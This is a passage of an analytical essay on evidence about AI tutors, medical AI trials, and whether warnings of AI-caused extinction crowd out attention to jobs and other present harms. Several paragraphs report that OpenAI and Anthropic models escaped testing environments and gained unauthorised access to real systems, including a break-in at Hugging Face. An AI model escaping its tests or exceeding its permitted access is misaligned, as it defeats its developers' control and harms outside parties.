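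aiX Weekly (2026), a newsletter on AI in higher education, describes a similar comparison of supervised and unsupervised work, in which fifth graders showed no detectable effect. They are the pupils least likely to use AI by themselves, so this fits the explanation that older students were letting AI do their practice. The newsletter also covers a Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university, which found grade inflation in courses exposed to AI. Higher grades don't prove that students learned less, but they make it harder for a teacher to notice if they did.

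Teachers' use of AI can also cause problems. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which students whose teachers had AI found their classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. Walker and colleagues report that a teaching-support tool lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers. This is consistent with Mollick's view that experts do best with AI, since weaker teachers are less able to spot bad suggestions.

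Free access to AI doesn't always do harm, though. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook chapter's worth of material to study for an exam that paid them for doing well. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read by themselves first. Students preparing for a paid exam have a good reason to use AI to understand the material, while someone with homework due may only want to finish it.

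### Three trials of AI tutors

The universal tutor is an attractive idea because good human tutoring works but few schools can afford it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that human tutoring raises results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and that intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year. Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses and got very different results.

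Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the most successful of the three. The trial involved 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the objectives and wrote the opening questions. Pupils then worked in pairs, sharing a device, and the teacher led a discussion of what they had learned. Teachers in the other classes got the same training but taught as usual.

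Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead. A gain of that size would move a pupil ranked in the middle of a hundred by maths score past ten others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, or from one place to 19. Google and Fab AI also put the gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That sounds much larger because, by the same benchmark, a typical pupil in a low- or middle-income country gains only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year.

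Google was evaluating its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. A bigger problem is that the Gemini classes also got devices, pair work and a new lesson structure, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists only 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. That could bias the result if the missing pupils differed between the two groups.

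Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, over two school years. They randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and questions rather than answers. The students were behind in maths and used the site in daily remedial sessions they already had to attend. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial sessions, some of which used maths software without a conversational AI.

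The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move the middle pupil in a line of 100 past two or three others. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for students who took part actively for a full year. Khan Academy's founder, Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" this higher figure. It is a fair estimate of what the whole programme does for students who stay in it. But Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy without the AI produces similar gains per hour of practice, so neither estimate is good evidence for the AI tutor.

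The students hardly used Khanmigo. Nearly all tried it at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. At about $15 per student a year, the programme may still be a bargain. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3, the programme yields about 40 times as much learning per dollar, though it would not be enough for a student who needs the full 0.3.

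The third trial, at the University of Maryland, had results that looked alarming. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors to receive a study assistant for their students, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all 2,379 students the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which could more easily be due to chance. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and other activities on the course website.

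However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the users accounted for the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades must have fallen by an average of 1.9 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the third percentile. An effect that large is hard to believe when many of the users opened the program only once.

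The assistant could have affected people who never used it, for example if instructors answered fewer questions because they expected the assistant to answer them. But with only 30 instructors in the trial, a few strict markers could also have ended up in one group by chance and shifted the average grade. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), "We don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has put off offering the assistant to everyone. The trial is poor evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, though it is good evidence that students may ignore a tutor they are given.

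### Why the results differ

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided when to use the AI | Teachers | Students, during set sessions | Students |
| How much students used it | About 15 hours in eight weeks | On a third of practice days | 15% used it at all |
| What it was set up to do | Ask guiding questions | Give hints, withhold answers | Mostly answer directly |
| Effect of having access, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.29 |

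Designers of AI tutors have worried most about stopping them from giving away answers, and the Turkish experiment shows why. The tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both mostly asked questions, so giving away answers can't explain why their results differed. In Sierra Leone, only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. The results differed because pupils there had a lesson to do with Gemini, a partner to do it with and a teacher waiting to discuss it, while a pupil in Tennessee who got a sum wrong had to decide to ask for help, and usually tried the next one instead.

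Asking a conversational tutor for help also takes skill, because students have to put into words what they don't understand, which is hardest for those who understand least. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way." In an earlier trial of another AI tutoring program, according to LA School Report, students averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended two half-hour sessions. Khan Academy has since redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

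Other studies also suggest that the teacher's role matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own ways of using AI in their classes. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that students mostly took with pen and paper under supervision. The Maryland result, also at university level, was the opposite. Instructors there could switch the assistant into a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of term.

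In Arizona, a maths tutor called Goblins let teachers choose the problems and let students talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, an unusually high share for educational software. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. The trial was not randomised. Some teachers gave Goblins to whole classes while others skipped it, and the more frequent users may already have been keener on maths.

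An AI tutor can match a human one when students use it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. This is a good example of Mollick's overhang, the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. It also suggests a better model would not have helped much in Tennessee, because students there weren't using the one they had.

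"Universal" is the least supported part of Mollick's phrase. In Sierra Leone, pupils gained 0.195 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of earlier maths skill. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one equally far below gained about 0.06. A tutor for everyone would have to help struggling pupils most, and Google and Fab AI accept that more capable models won't automatically do this.

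### How little of the research tests cause and effect

Stanford's collection of research on AI in schools held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Walker and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of them, or about 3%. Many of the others weren't designed to test cause and effect, since the collection includes surveys and reviews. Even among the 201 newly added papers that used an experiment or something close to one, only 32 met the standard. Much of the evidence comes from universities, and only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

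Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces their work, but that neither use helps consistently. Meltzer (2026) is blunter in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*: "Most AI tools don't help students learn." In some American studies, students kept their gains on a follow-up test given only three days to a week later, so the review leaves open whether the gains last longer.

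Combining many weak studies doesn't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of papers that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 papers reached a favourable conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Results were mixed in the Stanford review, where researchers screened each study for rigour.

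In September 2026, according to Education Week, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The evidence of harm is a reason for such restrictions, especially for work that AI can do outright. But the pupils in the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials were mostly of middle-school age, so a complete ban would also rule out the teacher-led lessons that had the best results. It also wouldn't stop students from pasting homework into a chatbot at home. Supervised exams and more written work in class would address that more directly.

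### What medical trials have measured

Mollick did not tell Mills which improvements in health care he expected. The largest relevant trial, Sweden's MASAI, tested an AI that reads X-rays, a narrower kind of system than the chatbots and agents in his book. Kristina Lång of Lund University led the trial, which screened more than 100,000 women for breast cancer. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores.

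The AI group's radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always better. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore included the number of cancers found between screenings, which radiologists had often missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the lighter workload did not make screening less safe. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

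Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a language model assistant across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Half the clinicians had the assistant, which read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. It was built on a model from OpenAI, which helped run the study. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt better, so the study shows better decisions, as judged from the records, but doesn't show better health. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, which makes a real benefit hard to detect by asking them.

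People who consult a chatbot themselves have fared worse. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer.

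Those models are now old, but more medical knowledge would not have closed a gap of 60 percentage points when they could already answer correctly 94.9% of the time. A chatbot that asked for the missing details might have closed it. The British volunteers, like the pupils in Tennessee, had to know what to ask, whereas the Kenyan assistant read the clinician's notes and flagged problems without being asked.

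## Whether talk of human extinction draws attention from other harms

Mills opened her interview by asking Mollick about the AI researchers who were warning of existential risk. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he replied. After a cut in the published text, he said he worried that "the focus on existential risk is stealing all the attention." He said 1,000 other things worried him and were "already going to happen", naming AI's effect on jobs first. He argued that if people direct the panic about AI towards extinction, they won't be able to talk about anything else.

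The phrase "doomsday hype" comes from Axios's title for the web page, and Mollick never uses it in his answers. Axios also summarised the interview as a warning about "AI's real risks", which implies that extinction isn't one of them, but Mollick didn't say that. Most of the conversation was about work, companies and his book, yet all of Axios's headlines for it were about doom or the apocalypse, which is a small piece of evidence for his complaint.

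Mollick had made a similar point on 18 September in *The Overhang*, where he wrote that he didn't think the people worried about AI's risks were wrong, but that "a sole focus on future AIs" ignores how capable AI already is. By November, the main thing he thought people were neglecting had changed from the unused abilities of existing models to harms and the policies that might prevent them.

### The September warnings

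On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent about three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

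Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence act as people intend. Marcus (2026) notes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar.

The public had some reason to listen, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon soon went on CNN to explain to Anderson Cooper why humanity might not be around in five years, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill.

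### What the critics object to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but rejects the scenario. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon, and he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also thinks a decade of such warnings has done harm by making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody says that AI could end the world.

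In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball is harsher about the claims but similarly generous about the people making them. He complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He also cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's worry that talk of extinction may conveniently hide these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

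Ball and Coxon also interpret the same event differently. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might wipe out humanity, he pointed to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Coxon sees this as a case of developers losing control of a model. Ball attributes it to poor security, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Both could be right, since OpenAI made the break-in easy and the model still did something its developers had told it not to do.

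Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, takes no side on how dangerous AI is. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because a technology that could end civilisation must also be able to do routine work such as answering emails. He points out that Elon Musk and others signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

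Mollick's position is harder to defend than Marcus's or Ball's in one respect. If extinction is a fantasy, the attention it gets is wasted no matter what it displaces. But Mollick says people should worry about extinction, so his complaint holds only if this attention comes at the expense of something that needs it more.

The claims that talk of extinction draws attention from other harms and that it increases investment are both about cause and effect. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and philosophers have since examined the reasoning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a version of the argument in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people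 more worried about extinction. If so, Marcus has the order reversed. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the pause letter. It is easier to test whether warnings reduce people's concern about present harms, or crowd other subjects out of the news or Congress.

### Experiments on people's concern

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction makes people less concerned about AI's other harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

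Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

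If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. These are the differences Hoes and Gilardi found:

| What people rated after reading about extinction | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
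| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people who read them think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings went up in three of the four rows about AI's effects, including the two on how capable AI is of immediate harm and how likely that harm is.

The −0.42 is the only result that supports Mollick's view. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. But the researchers registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop just misses significance (p = 0.051). It also did not appear in June, when the figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small drop in perceived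 impact therefore remains possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely. The May experiment did differ in some ways, including its sample, which was half British.

In all the June groups, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if existential harm means human extinction. Some participants may not have taken the extinction scenario literally, or may have been rating how bad it felt.

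Supporters of the warnings welcomed the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a refutation of the distraction argument, and adds that Hoes's description of the existential risks as "sci-fi doom" suggests that any bias she had would have favored that argument. Hoes makes a more careful claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

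Her caution makes sense, because someone can be equally concerned about two dangers and still give far more attention to one. The experiment also added headlines without removing any, whereas a front-page story about extinction takes space that another story could have had. And participants answered right after reading five short items, which is much less exposure than several weeks of news. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment since the warnings of September 2026, so the closest thing to a replication is the June 2024 study, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to check their own earlier results.

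### Polls before and after September

In September 2026, Americans across the country had a stronger exposure to talk of human extinction. Pollsters had been asking them about AI all year, so the polls offer a rough check on whether other worries shrank.

Worry about extinction has grown since 2023, though not among everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned about future AI threatening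 human survival.

Concern about more ordinary harms did not fall. Quinnipiac University asked people in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Worry about work rose. In a survey of 5,062 adults conducted between 28 September and 4 October, many more people than before were very concerned that those who want work can't find it (Brown and Rothschild, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, 2026). In October, a Chapman University survey found people more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026).

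Some of this worry was already building. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to cut the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, with the sharpest rise among adults under 30. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup published that last figure a week after Coxon's posts, too soon for the posts to explain much of the increase.

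The polls can't rule out that a weak job market for beginners raised worry about jobs regardless of the warnings, and that the worry would have risen further with fewer of them. But if the warnings had taken all the attention, as Mollick puts it, a jump in worry about jobs three weeks later would be surprising.

People can tell a pollster that they are very worried about ten things at once, so questions that force a choice are closer to what Mollick means by attention. When Quinnipiac University asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That result supports Ball, who wants people to hold humans responsible, more than it supports Mollick, because a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would also count as a human using AI.

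Another forced choice suggests that people who expect extinction hardly act on the belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did list it. People who expected extinction were therefore only about as likely as other voters to make AI a priority. At least before September, fear of extinction took up very little of voters' attention.

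Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did least to move people to act, while those about jobs and children did most. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in a story about extinction. Engagious, a polling consultancy, found in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that quoting the warnings of Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic was fairly convincing to liberals and unconvincing to conservatives, which fits the split in YouGov's figures. This research gives campaigners a practical reason to take Mollick's advice and talk about jobs, and it suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention.

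### News coverage

Before the warnings, extinction was a minor subject in news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified coverage in 27 countries by the kind of risk it described. Societal risks accounted for 50.6% of the articles and existential risks for 7.24%. Environmental risks had the smallest share, 1.86%, so if any subject was neglected, it was probably that one. A later analysis of news in six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), put social, economic and environmental risks in one category and found that it got the most coverage.

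Both counts are from 2025 or earlier. Extinction's share must have been much higher in the second week of September 2026. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts got huge coverage because such things always do.

A larger share of coverage for extinction wouldn't prove Mollick's point, though. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in August, including seven about extinction and 50 about effects on society. In September it runs 130, and the 30 extra stories are all about extinction. The share about society falls from 50% to 38%, even though the newspaper still runs 50 of those stories. If it could print only 100 stories, the 30 new ones would have to replace others. To test the claim, researchers would have to count stories about jobs, schools and fraud before and after 8 September. A fall in their number, not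 just their share, would support Mollick.

Reporters were still covering jobs after the warnings, since Axios ran Brown and Rothschild's story five weeks later. But we can't tell from a handful of articles how many others editors turned down.

These counts also leave out who is quoted, which Mollick raised in his own advice to journalists. When Mills asked which story reporters were missing, Mollick said he would love detailed accounts of what is happening inside companies, and that he was shocked by how rarely workers and managers appear: "It's all tech people talk." An article about jobs that quotes only AI executives would count as coverage of a present harm but would still have the fault he complains of. Ball objects in much the same way to interviewers who treat AI researchers as authorities on how the world might end. Editors may find it easier to change whom they quote than to decide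 how much space extinction deserves.

### Bills in Congress

Displacement of attention from other harms is most plausible in Congress, because lawmakers have limited time and can push only a few bills at once. The experiments also provide the least evidence about Congress. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

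The warnings influenced what some politicians proposed. Within a day, Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it that month. By December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's version would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders by doing something nobody intended.

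These proposals mostly deal with what a powerful model might do, and hardly at all with the policy Mollick called for, encouraging companies to use AI for augmentation. This is weak support for his view, because Transformer was describing bills about the most advanced models and would not have listed a bill on apprenticeships or payroll tax. To show whether other subjects lost attention, we would need to count all the AI bills and the hearings and votes they got.

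None of the four proposals has become law, so people worried about extinction have not yet gained much from Congress. The alarm may also help lawmakers who care about jobs, if it makes colleagues who used to ignore AI willing to discuss it. Local officials kept acting on present harms. The restrictions on students' use of AI in New York City and Los Angeles date from the same September as Coxon's posts, although school districts don't compete with the Senate for time.

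Warnings about extinction may therefore be drawing attention from other harms in Congress, but this is unproven. None of the evidence from the public, the news or Congress supports the claim that the warnings are taking *all* the attention.

### The case for putting extinction first

People who think extinction should get more attention than anything else begin with the size of the possible harm. If AI has a 10% chance of killing about eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. Even if Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times too high, the expected number is eight million, and neither figure includes people who would have been born later. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to *Nature*'s editorial, takes its title from the principle that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously.

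Ball's objection that Hubinger's number has no basis is fair, and multiplying it by eight billion doesn't make it better founded. But the number is not unusual among specialists. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Dismissing the risk requires confidence that the true figure is far lower, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence either.

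How a senator should spend the next hour still depends on what that hour would achieve, not just on the size of the risk. Marcus writes that none of the safety research sponsored by people who fear extinction has led to a working solution to the core problem. If he is right, more talk of extinction might do little good, however great the danger, while an hour spent on apprenticeships might do some. Supporters of a pause could answer that their proposal needs only enough political pressure, not a technical solution, and that public warnings create that pressure.

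They also dispute that extinction is a problem for later. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown, and it gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so on that forecast even a law passed in December 2026 might come too late.

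Other forecasters expect AI progress to take much longer. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI would be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters' predictions for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad were ten years too late, so their caution about AI deserves somewhat less weight.

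However, short timelines do not easily justify ranking extinction above job loss. An AI that beats experts at virtually everything would also close the small gaps in AI's abilities on which Mollick's hopes for human workers depend. If it arrives in 2027, Congress has as little time to prepare for job losses as it does for losing control of AI.

The more conciliatory reply is that many measures serve both camps. An independent inspection of the test from which OpenAI's model escaped might have found the open route to the internet. Such an inspection would please both Coxon, who fears another escape, and Ball, who wants OpenAI held accountable for this one. Liability also serves both. A developer that has to pay when its agent deletes somebody else's files has a reason to build agents that stay within their instructions, and such agents are presumably less likely to do something much worse.

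The public seems to like this approach. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Engagious tested six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips and more say for citizens over data centres. People supported them whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A politician could probably pass such laws without settling the argument about extinction.

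Testing and liability do much less to protect jobs. When a company stops hiring junior programmers because an agent does their work, the agent has passed its tests and injured nobody, so there is no one to sue. The same is true when a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote as requested. Tax changes, training and supervised exams have to compete for attention separately, and Mollick's worry is most reasonable when applied to these measures.
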